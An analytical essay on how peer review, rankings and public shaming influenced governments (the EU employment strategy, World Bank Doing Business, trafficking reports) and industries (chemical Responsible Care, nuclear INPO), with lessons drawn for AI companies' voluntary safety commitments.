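Austria was already moving towards activation when the European Employment Strategy (EES) began. In 1994 it had turned its employment service into a separate agency, for which the ministry set goals. Its first national action plan under the EES turned the European guidelines into numerical targets for 2002. The government aimed to halve the flow of both young people and adults into long-term unemployment, and to have 20% of the unemployed in training or a similar programme. The agency then included these targets in its business reports, and the government and others used them as a standard for judging its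 work.

Money also helped. In the mid to late 1990s, the European Social Fund, which pays for employment and training projects, covered almost a third of Austria's budget for active labour market policy. That budget grew from about €250 million in the early 1990s to €641 million in 2000. A new right-wing coalition then froze it, and Austria narrowly missed its targets in 2002. Spending rose again after record youth unemployment became an election issue. Weishaupt's interviewees agreed that the EES had not started Austria's reforms, but most thought it had strengthened and accelerated them.

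In Ireland the EES seems to have done more. Irish employment offices had never called in many benefit claimants, and they rarely imposed penalties. In September 1998 the government began writing to people under 25 who had been out of work for six months. They had to attend an interview, where an adviser drew up a plan and looked for a job or training place. Under the first EES guideline, governments were supposed to offer young people a fresh start within six months, so the scheme's timing and content fit. Rory O'Donnell, the director of Ireland's National Economic and Social Council, described the scheme as a response to that guideline, and several people close to the decision told Weishaupt the same.

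Even here, civil servants in the employment department in Dublin had already been keen to introduce such a scheme, and the EES gave them an argument that carried weight with politicians. The scheme was also cheap. Many recipients of the letter either came in for an interview or stopped claiming, and as one observer put it, "all it takes is one stamp". The government later extended the scheme to everyone aged 18 to 64 and shortened the wait to three months.

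The Irish case doesn't fit well with the theory that governments learned from peer review. The new scheme started in 1998, before the peer reviews that van Vliet and Koster counted, and Ireland attended only six of those reviews by 2004, fewer than any other EU member in their study. A written guideline with a deadline, and officials who wanted to use it, were apparently enough without peer review.

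Childcare was a harder test, because conservative parties in both countries objected to public nurseries on principle. At the Barcelona summit in 2002, EU leaders agreed to provide childcare by 2010 for at least 90% of children between three and school age and at least 33% of those under three. The Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, agreed to these targets, but his government then offered no federal money to meet them. In 2005, fewer than 9% of Austrian children under three had a childcare place.

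The targets still mattered because campaigners could remind governments that they had agreed to them. Austrian trade unions cited them when they called for more nurseries, the association of industrialists joined the campaign, and the Social Democrats made childcare a main theme of the 2006 election. The coalition that followed agreed to spend €20 million a year for three years, with matching funds from the regions. In Ireland, employers, unions and more than 20 children's organisations pressed for public money, and in 2006 the government launched a programme to create 50,000 places. Both governments compromised with conservative voters by combining new places with payments that parents could use to stay at home. Weishaupt doubted that many Irish politicians had changed their minds about childcare.

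Interviews have weaknesses, as Weishaupt acknowledged. Politicians like to take credit for their policies, and officials who work on European coordination have an interest in its success. There were also other pressures for the same policies, since Ireland's economy was booming and employers feared losing skilled women who had children. The evidence that coordination influenced Ireland's activation scheme is stronger, because the scheme followed the guideline quickly and resembled it closely.

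### Inside the peer reviews

In an EES peer review, a government hosted officials and experts from other countries to discuss one of its programmes. Between 1999 and 2004, according to van Vliet and Koster, EU members took part in an average of 12 reviews each on activation, or about two a year. The UK attended the most, with 17, and Norway, which was not an EU member, attended four.

Some participants did pick up ideas. Finland drew on Swedish, Dutch, Danish and Austrian practice when it introduced more individual help for jobseekers, and Belgian and French officials learned more about their own practices. But Casey and Gold, who studied the programme in 2005, found that it had a limited effect on policy. Zeitlin and others replied that Casey and Gold had looked for governments that copied a whole policy from abroad, while the EES left countries free to adapt what they saw. This reply is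 fair, but it makes the claim of learning much harder to test, because almost any reform resembles something that officials have seen in another country.

Lessons from open coordination did not necessarily reach anyone who could use them. Kröger reported that senior politicians were mostly absent from the open method. The civil servants who attended often lacked the language skills for a real discussion, and had neither the money nor the authority to make their ministry act on what they heard. Horvath, another contributor to Kröger's collection, studied the Social Protection Committee, where officials coordinated policy on poverty, pensions and health care. She found many delegates, rapid turnover and agendas so crowded that delegates hoped "not everybody will speak". Delegates also came with instructions from home, which limited what they could concede.

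A deeper problem was that the EES used largely the same reports and meetings for learning and shaming, and the two conflicted. Officials are more likely to discuss their failures if they trust the people in the room, and Kröger explained that this trust depended on keeping officials away from public attention. Numerical targets and public comparisons encouraged them to compete and bargain instead. Shaming a reluctant government requires publicity, which gives its officials a reason to say less.

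Lelie and Vanhercke (2013) took a more positive view in *Inside the Social OMC's Learning Tools*. They argued that the equivalent procedures in social policy were more varied than critics supposed, involved more kinds of people and had more "bite". They also pointed out that member states chose in 2011 to continue the process, which its supporters hoped would counter a tendency in Brussels to see social protection only as a cost. That decision shows that some governments valued the process, and Lelie, a Belgian social security official, could speak about this with some authority, but it does not show that their policies changed.

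Researchers found that officials in Belgium learned from open coordination and that its national and regional authorities cooperated in new ways. But van Vliet found that Belgium had made its labour market policies less active, the opposite of what the European Employment Strategy (EES) recommended.

The method had a more tangible effect on information. Kröger cited research by Hamel and Vanhercke that found European coordination had improved national statistics and cooperation between ministries. Other studies found that governments consulted charities and campaign groups more often when they drafted their plans. A minister cannot tell from an employment rate which policy produced it, and some researchers worried that governments would manipulate the indicators. But without comparable figures, nobody could have said which countries were behind. Comparable figures alone would be an improvement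 for AI companies, which each choose their own indicators.

### Where the method had an effect

Armingeon (2007) examined activation policy in 22 established democracies from 1985 to 2002. The EU and the OECD were giving similar advice, and Armingeon argued that their influence depended on how well their proposals fitted a country's existing policies and politics. The later studies support this. Copeland and ter Haar found that governments acted mostly on their own priorities. Austria accepted activation easily but resisted public childcare for years.

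But a good fit could be partial. The Irish government as a whole had no plan to call in young claimants before 1998, and neither country's conservative parties wanted public nurseries. In each case, some domestic group wanted the reform but was not strong enough to get it alone. The EES was most useful in these cases because supporters could quote the European text as a promise, although it did not persuade opponents. This effect is less trivial than "shallow compliance" suggests. A safety team at an AI company could use the company's framework in the same way, provided that it contains something definite enough to quote.

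The texts that people quoted set specific targets. Targets such as an offer within six months or childcare for 33% of children under three left governments little room to claim that they had already complied. The Council's recommendations, which officials had softened to avoid offence, were easier to ignore.

Money from the European Social Fund made a difference too, especially in the early years. It paid for programmes that governments might otherwise have cut, and Irish officials had to write a long-term plan before they received it. López-Santana, whom Kröger cites, found that local authorities were more willing to experiment when funding or technical help came with the guidelines. The Seoul commitments offer AI companies no such funding or help.

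Domestic politics often decided when open coordination took effect. In Austria, Schüssel's government ignored the childcare targets for more than four years after he agreed to them, and the federal government funded new childcare places only after an election brought the Social Democrats back into office.

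## When do rankings and public shaming change what governments do?

Some rankings have put far more pressure on governments than the open method did. For over a decade, presidents and prime ministers openly competed to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which compared how easy countries made it to run a small firm. Governments have also passed laws after the United States graded them on human trafficking, or after an international body listed them as weak on money laundering. In other cases, public criticism has changed what governments promised more than what they did, and sometimes it has made things worse.

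### The ranking that governments wanted to climb

The World Bank had long used loans and technical advice to influence economic policy in poorer countries. In the early 2000s it also began publishing data on business regulation, such as how many days and official procedures it took to register a firm, and how much it cost. From 2006 it ranked every country it covered. No government had to act on its rank, but Bank staff had explained in 2005 why they expected a single number to create pressure: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

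In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) collected evidence that governments wanted to rise in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. They found 51 news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the ranking. Officials from half of those countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Vladimir Putin, for instance, wanted Russia to climb from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

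By 2015, more than 50 governments had a committee that used the World Bank's Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these governments made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 for other governments. They rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. They also gained almost twice as many places per reform, which suggests that they chose reforms partly for their effect on the ranking. But Doshi and colleagues did not know when each committee began, and governments that set one up were probably keener on reform already.

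A better test is whether reform sped up once the Bank began to rank every country. Doshi and colleagues used data from 134 countries to look for a break in 2006 in four measures of how hard it was to start a business. After allowing for the improvement already under way, they found that the official cost of starting a business dropped by about a further 5% and the number of procedures by about 2%. Both estimates were significant only at the 10% level, and there was no clear break in waiting times or minimum capital. They called the effects modest and pointed out that the Bank had introduced its data and rankings gradually, which would blur any break. Since the Bank ranked all the countries at once, they also had no unranked group for comparison.

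Many officials said that a better rank would attract investors. To test whether investors paid attention to rank, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals four economic facts about an unnamed country, which were India's. They told some that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, told others that it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. Those told 130th rated their likelihood of recommending investment about one point lower, on a seven-point scale, than those told 30th. Their ratings were also lower than those of people who saw no rank, although that difference shrank to 0.6 points and became statistically weak after controls for the investors' backgrounds. The higher rank had no detectable advantage over no rank. So a bad rank may have hurt governments more than a good one helped them, at least among investors who know little else about a country.

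India had in fact ranked 130th. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to reach the top 50 and later the top 30. His government drew up 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly, and reported cutting the time to register a business from 27 days to one. The government then ranked India's own states on a similar scale, and Modi's finance minister used the results to attack a political opponent before an election in Bihar. Doshi and colleagues thought that Modi would have pursued reform anyway, but that the ranking influenced which reforms he chose. In this respect it worked much like the European guidelines that Irish civil servants and Austrian campaigners quoted at home, except that Modi could point to a number any voter understood.

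### How the ranking invited gaming

The easiest way for a government to rise in the ranking was to change only what the World Bank measured. Bank staff asked local experts, mostly lawyers, how long a procedure would take a hypothetical firm that followed every rule. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a review that the Bank commissioned from outside economists, compared this method with surveys that asked real firms about their experience. Across countries, the two measures of the time needed to start a business were almost uncorrelated. A government could therefore shorten an official procedure and rise in the ranking while firms waited as long as before.

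Alfaro and colleagues reported that some governments made minor technical changes to improve their rank. Others rejected sound advice from the Bank's own experts because the index rewarded something different. The index also gave better scores for lower business taxes, until the Bank set a floor below which lower rates earned no extra credit. Research had linked good scores to good outcomes, such as less corruption, but almost all of it compared countries at one point in time. Only one of the studies the Bank cited in support of its indicators tested whether countries that improved their scores then did better.

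Governments could also influence the experts who supplied the answers. The Bank had about seven experts per topic in an average country, and sometimes only one or two. Some experts let the Bank publish their names. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed experts how to respond.

The most damaging pressure came from inside the Bank. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs how China's rank changed in October 2017. Chinese officials had complained for months that 78th place did not reflect their reforms, and the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. The final draft put China at 85th because its score had improved less than those of countries ranked near it.

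Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for another solution. Staff considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but this would have raised other countries too. A few managers then searched for data points they could plausibly question and changed three. The published report put China back at 78th. Machen and colleagues did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly. The South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’* reported that Georgieva strongly denied the findings.

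Two years later, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. The Bank was selling Saudi Arabia advice at the time, including on how to rank higher. Alfaro and colleagues recommended banning such contracts, since the Bank was coaching a government for a fee and then grading it. An internal audit found that nine of the 15 staff who worked on the ranking had felt pressure to manipulate data, and that eight of them had complied.

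The World Bank discontinued the *Doing Business* report in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). Eight years earlier, an independent panel had urged it to keep the data but stop ranking countries, because the results could mislead (Pryke and Davies, 2013, *A clean break from Doing Business rankings*). Alfaro and colleagues gave the same advice and argued that the overall rank had invited the interference. They were probably right, but prime ministers had also paid attention because of the overall rank. The European Commission never published the league table that Kok's group proposed, so it avoided this trouble but also gave up the pressure that a ranking puts on governments.

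### Shame, aid and banks

A government that reacts to a bad grade may be ashamed or may fear losing money. The US State Department's yearly reports on human trafficking, published since 2001, help separate these motives. They sort countries into tiers, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied whether countries then passed laws that fully criminalised trafficking. Fewer than 10% of countries had done so when the reports began, and about 70% had by 2012.

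Using data from 2000 to 2011, Kelley and Simmons estimated how likely a country without such a law was to pass one in a given year. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass one as countries outside it. The association was strongest for the worst grades. Tier 3 countries were about seven or eight times as likely to pass a law, and watch list countries were nearly five times as likely. Tier 2, a mild criticism, made much less difference. After a country first fell to the watch list or below, its chance of passing a law roughly doubled by the third year.

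Aid does not seem to explain much of why governments responded to the reports. US law has tied aid to the grades since 2004, but the government has usually waived the penalty. Countries that received no American aid also responded, while aid by itself had little effect on countries the reports did not cover. Countries that passed a law did not get more aid afterwards. The fear of losing aid may still have helped in some countries. When Honduras received a Tier 2 grade, a Honduran newspaper mentioned this fear alongside the government's "legal and moral obligation".

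These figures cannot prove that the reports caused the laws, because the State Department did not choose countries at random. It included countries where it had evidence of at least 100 trafficking cases, and it gave the worst grades more often to corrupt and repressive governments. Repressive governments were less likely to pass a law, so this pattern is more likely to have hidden an effect than created one. The results also held when Kelley and Simmons left out EU members, which had to criminalise trafficking anyway. But a United Nations treaty of 2000 was pushing countries in the same direction, and controlling for ratification may not remove all of its influence. Kelley and Simmons also measured only whether countries passed laws, which is easier than enforcing them, so some of the response could be compliance on paper only.

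With money laundering, the pressure more likely comes from banks. The Financial Action Task Force, a body set up by large economies, issues non-binding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and publicly lists countries that fall short. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. On this account, international banks enforce the standards by moving business away from listed countries, which then face delayed payments and higher costs, according to a talk at UCLA on the same research. Morse expected this to happen only where banks trust the assessor and the listed country competes for their money.

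Other researchers doubt that banks react so strongly. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), an unfinished working paper, reports results that "question the market mechanism interpretation" and begins to look for other explanations. Both sides could be partly right, because a finance minister who expects banks to leave may change the law before any do. With Doing Business, officials likewise acted on what they believed investors thought, and nobody established that the rank itself brought in much investment.

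A list's effect also depends on who controls it. In 2019 the European Commission drew up its own list of countries with weak financial-crime rules, but the EU's member states rejected it, according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*.

### Reviews by other governments

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, in which governments promised to prosecute companies that bribe foreign officials, probably has the strongest formal system of peer review. Experts from two countries examine a third, visit it and question its prosecutors, companies and campaigners. The government under review can dispute the findings but cannot veto the published report, unlike governments that received advice under the European Employment Strategy.

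Britain felt this pressure after its prosecutors dropped an investigation into arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia in 2006. The other governments sharply criticised its outdated bribery law, and Parliament passed a much stricter one in 2010, although British reformers had wanted a new law for years. Companies also seem to have reacted. Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, surveyed foreign firms in Vietnam with a technique that concealed individual answers about bribes. From 2010, when the reviews turned to enforcement, firms from convention countries reduced their bribery relative to other foreign firms.

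Prosecutions were much slower to follow. The anti-corruption group Transparency International rated 47 large exporters in *Exporting Corruption* (2022) and found active enforcement in only two, the United States and Switzerland. After two decades of demanding reviews, nearly all the members had a law, but few used it much. A government that prosecutes its own exporters may hand contracts to foreign rivals, and critical reports did not change that. The convention is also a binding treaty, unlike the open method, so the reviewers were asking governments to meet a legal obligation.

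Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, had people play a laboratory game for money in which a group could avoid a shared loss if its members contributed enough. Each group set a common target, then its members announced individual pledges and decided how much to contribute. In some groups, members also reviewed one another. Review led to higher targets and larger pledges but had little effect on contributions. The experiment may understate what review can do, because the players didn't face voters and journalists as climate ministers do. It still shows that ambitious pledges are poor evidence that a review is working.

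Voters could supply some of the missing pressure. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target and relies on other countries to criticise those that do too little. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, tested such criticism in surveys of Americans and found that it increased support for keeping the promise. The effect was largest when the government had done part of what it promised, and the government could weaken it by defending its record. Democrats were more receptive than Republicans. The surveys measured public opinion, and a government would still have to decide that this opinion mattered more than the cost of cutting emissions.

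### When shaming fails or backfires

Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, examined public criticism of human rights abuses in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Criticized governments often reduced some violations but continued or even increased others. Hafner-Burton suggested that some governments couldn't stop every kind of abuse, for instance because they did not fully control their police. Others made visible improvements, such as holding elections, and used more violence to offset the control they lost as a result. Like governments that gamed Doing Business, this second group improved what critics were watching and compensated elsewhere, but with much worse consequences.

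The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The relational politics of shaming*, studied a United Nations procedure in which governments review each other's human rights records. Governments criticised their strategic partners less harshly, but the governments under review accepted partners' recommendations more often than similar ones from other countries. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman (2023) argued that criticism from a rival can provoke defiance, because leaders gain support at home by standing up to a foreign enemy. Governments are therefore least inclined to criticise the countries they could influence most, and the harshest criticism is often easy to dismiss.

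### What the effective cases had in common

Doing Business, the trafficking tiers and the money-laundering lists all gave governments a rank or category that outsiders could understand at once. The contrast between Tier 2 and the watch list suggests that a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct adds to the pressure. The grades did not have to be very accurate to put pressure on governments. Kelley and Simmons accepted that the State Department's tiers were "hardly scientific", and investors reacted to Doing Business ranks that had little to do with what firms experienced.

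A ranking's accuracy matters more for the direction of the pressure it creates. If the ranked party can influence the data, it can climb more easily that way than by changing its conduct. Doing Business was formally independent of governments, but that was not enough to protect it, because the World Bank needed China's support and Saudi Arabia's fees. Alfaro and colleagues proposed using larger samples of anonymous respondents and publishing the raw data, which would have made manipulation harder. Anyone who compiles a scorecard from AI companies' test results starts from a weaker position, because the companies run most of the tests on their own models.

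Somebody who matters to the government also has to care about the grade. In these cases that was investors, banks, voters or a powerful ally, and it was enough for the government to believe they would react. Reports on the European national action plans had no comparable audience in most countries, which may be one reason ministers could ignore them.

Finally, the governments that responded usually had little to lose by doing so. A parliament can pass a trafficking law or abolish a registration form within a year or two without much harm to anyone powerful. The same kind of publicity achieved much less when governments had far more to lose, such as by prosecuting a major exporter or giving up political violence. Publishing a safety framework is about as easy as passing a law that nobody enforces, but holding back a finished AI model would belong with the harder cases.

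## When does peer pressure work among competing companies?

AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors, so other industries may be a better guide to their behaviour than governments. American nuclear operators set up a body in 1979 to inspect each other's plants, which now run far more reliably. The American chemical industry started a gentler programme in 1989, and researchers found no sign that its members cut pollution faster than other firms. Each industry acted after a disaster that damaged every company's reputation, so fear of disgrace cannot explain the different results. The nuclear operators also had outside inspectors, serious consequences for a bad score and a strong regulator, and at first they hardly competed with each other.

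### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most people did not distinguish one company from another (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations tend to adopt environmental codes when people think a whole industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe.

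The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but like today's AI safety frameworks, it let each company choose its own targets. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

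Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. The association held thousands of meetings a year, partly so that leading firms could find the laggards and press them to improve. It considered shaming its most effective tool. But a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to carry out the codes.

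King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. This gave them figures for members and non-members from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms; 130 of these firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its line of business, and scored each plant by how far above or below that level it was.

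Responsible Care's members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly after 1990. The gap in their rates of improvement was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, though that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the program had made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

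The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. But non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to firms outside it. Lenox later credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

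King and Lenox explained the result with two ideas from economics. A programme without sanctions may attract firms that want to hide a poor record behind a respectable label (adverse selection). It also lets members adopt the label and skip the work (moral hazard). If outsiders cannot tell members apart, the label protects all of them. After an accident, a company can even cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice.

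Their evidence fits moral hazard better than adverse selection. The association made all its existing members take part, so many of the programme's poor performers were probably already members. Firms that joined later were dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so were firms that left, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to sign up. Under either explanation, membership was no evidence that a company was cleaner than its competitors. A signature on the Seoul commitments is similarly weak evidence that an AI company is careful.

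By 2002 the association had tightened Responsible Care by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's article for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King argues that effective programmes usually have an outside threat to discipline members and an impartial way to check compliance.

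### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania threatened the future of every other nuclear operator in the United States. That year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation. Its 22 members include every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the country. INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from the industry, and a yearly budget of about $110 million. It explained its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the commission published in May 2026.

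A team visits each plant about every two years. The larger reviews involve 18 to 25 specialists, including people who work at other companies' plants. They watch operators respond to simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the owner's chief executive. Between visits, it tracks the plant's monthly data, and it gives weaker plants closer attention and more help.

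Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and a harsh but private peer review, rather than to federal authority, penalties or public embarrassment. This understates the penalties, because INPO shares its evaluation reports with the industry's collective insurer, and the results affect what members pay. The commentator Jack Devanney thought it would be nearly impossible for a plant outside INPO to get insurance.

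If a company ignores INPO's advice, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. INPO must also make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learns of any breach of federal rules that the company has not reported. By 2000, according to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

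Nuclear executives also have a strong reason to criticise each other. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, explains that a significant accident at any plant would cause trouble for the whole industry. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident, so in effect, as Devanney pointed out, they insure one another. European governments had no such stake in each other's performance.

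Chemical executives also criticised each other in private, but they relied only on each company's own assessment. At INPO, the criticism is based on what inspectors saw inside the plant. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to talk to those inspectors, which partly resolves the conflict between learning and shaming that was a problem in the European peer reviews. But it also prevents the public from seeing which plants scored badly.

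American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s. This large improvement is not a direct measure of safety. It also does not show how much INPO contributed, because the regulator inspected the same plants and every American operator belonged to INPO. Owners also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since a plant earns money only while it runs and many faults that endanger a reactor also shut it down.

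Private criticism did not always work quickly. Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by a campaign group, quotes a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the head of the company that owned Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant. INPO had found 431 shortfalls there, and Pate wrote that staff performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change. The regulator assessed the company's performance from February 1986 to May 1987 as unacceptable.

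Joseph Rees considered INPO highly successful, and King and Lenox drew on his work to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Some utilities have since begun to compete, and INPO reports that they still share safety information. But Place told Gallier that INPO had not communicated much with some developers of new reactors. It was drafting non-disclosure agreements with others so that they would discuss their designs. AI companies are probably more like these newcomers than like the old utilities.

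### Aviation and oil

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied nuclear power and aviation and concluded that industry consortia had been key to making both safer. They argued that similar groups could help with AI by using the companies' own expertise, and made recommendations to the Frontier Model Forum and national regulators.

Airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. They examined flight data and reports from users to find hazards before they caused accidents. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposed a similar group for AI companies. It described them as mostly working on safety individually and waiting for mistakes before acting.

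However, airlines do not rely on goodwill alone. European law requires them to report safety incidents and requires authorities to exchange the information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses aviation as a model, warns that the comparison is imperfect because AI changes quickly and experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy.

The oil industry shows why it matters which organisation runs self-policing. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission called for self-policing on INPO's model to supplement government oversight, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute should lead this, as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported. The institute already set technical standards, but it was also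 the industry's main lobbyist. INPO avoids campaigning for nuclear power because this could undermine its credibility.

### When companies follow through

Most of these cases involve one industry at a time, which makes it hard to tell which feature mattered. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) compared many American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to carry out a promise to regulate themselves if regulators watched both them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

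The finding about threats may be consistent with the idea that voluntary action needs the threat of legislation, because a company that makes a promise only to escape a threat may lose interest once the threat has passed. Héritier and Eckert also saw this danger in European industry. Steady inspection avoids the problem because it continues after the promise.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. They concluded that self-regulation could support ordinary enforcement but not replace it. Peer pressure alone is therefore least reliable for the companies that most need to change.

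### Why a company might keep one promise and break another

A simple model can show how these influences combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its terms for AI companies. A company keeps a commitment if

b + pL > c + qg

- b is the company's own benefit from keeping the commitment, such as fewer accidents or easier recruitment.
- p is the chance that somebody notices a breach, and L is what the company then loses.
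- c is the direct cost of keeping the commitment.
- q is the chance that rivals do not do the same, and g is what the company loses by acting alone.

The figures below are invented. They compare publishing a safety framework with delaying a profitable model for several months to improve its safeguards.

| | Publishing a framework | Delaying a profitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Own benefit (b) | $2 million | $50 million |
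| Chance that somebody notices a breach (p) | 95% | 20% |
| Loss if they do (L) | $10 million | $500 million |
| Direct cost (c) | $1 million | $300 million |
| Chance that rivals do not match it (q) | 30% | 80% |
| Loss from acting alone (g) | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Total in favour of keeping it (b + pL) | $11.5 million | $150 million |
| Total against (c + qg) | $1.3 million | $1.1 billion |

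Peer pressure easily gets companies to publish a safety framework. Anyone can see whether a company has published one, criticism for not publishing would cost more than writing one, and a rival that refuses gains almost nothing. The expected cost of being caught accounts for $9.5 million of the $11.5 million.

The total against delaying far exceeds the total in favour, and neither better monitoring nor an agreement among rivals would be enough by itself to change that. If outsiders were certain to notice a breach, the total in favour would rise to $550 million, still only half the total against. If all the rivals delayed too, delaying would still cost the company $300 million, against $150 million in its favour. Both changes together could work. With certain detection, the company would keep its promise as long as the chance of rivals breaking theirs stayed below 25%.

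Larger penalties are another option. With the chances of detection and of rivals going ahead unchanged, the company would have to expect to lose more than $5.25 billion if caught. Criticism from other companies is unlikely to cost that much, but losing a licence or insurance might.

The model helps explain the difference between the two American programmes. Under Responsible Care, the chance of detection was low because companies assessed themselves, and the penalty was small because the association expelled nobody. INPO's inspections raised the chance of detection, while insurance and the regulator raised the penalty. A company also risked little by acting alone, since every operator belonged to INPO and competition was limited.

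In real decisions, the model's terms affect each other, because critics may forgive a company for a breach that all its rivals committed too. The model also counts only the company's own gains and losses. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, pointed out that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. A disaster could harm many people outside the industry as well. A company could therefore break a promise that was well worth keeping for society. But leaders who care about safety for its own sake may keep a promise that looks unprofitable.

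### How AI companies differ from governments

Competition is the main disadvantage for AI companies. A labour ministry usually lost almost nothing by acting alone, but for an AI company that delays a release, that loss may be the largest term in the model. A formal agreement to delay together could also conflict with competition law. King and Lenox noted that American antitrust rules often restrict how far companies can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement.

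Leaving is also easier for AI companies. An EU member could ignore the employment guidelines, but it stayed in the same meetings and received another assessment the next year. An AI company can abandon or rewrite a voluntary commitment, and some have already withdrawn promises to pause. INPO's members could in principle leave too, but they would risk losing their insurance and would still face the regulator. There are about as many Seoul signatories as INPO members, but no single regulator oversees all the signatories.

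The speed at which AI companies can act could make peer pressure more or less effective. A chief executive can order new tests within days, whereas a European reform might need a coalition agreement, a budget and a vote in parliament. But the company can drop a safeguard just as quickly. Inspections also go out of date quickly. INPO's two-year cycle suits reactors that operate for decades, but an AI company may release several models in that time, each with abilities the last inspection did not cover.

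Governments had less control over the evidence because the open method relied largely on official statistics. King and Lenox also relied on public data, and they remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because outsiders could not see what individual firms did. AI companies are closer to those industries because they run most of their own tests. INPO shows that competitors can agree to report the same data to a common body, but its members all run similar reactors and have a clear idea of what can go wrong with them.

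Some conditions favor peer pressure among frontier AI companies. There are few leading developers, so they are easier to watch, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that practices they adopt are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. In a small group, each company also bears a larger share of any damage to the industry's reputation, so it has more reason to restrain the others.

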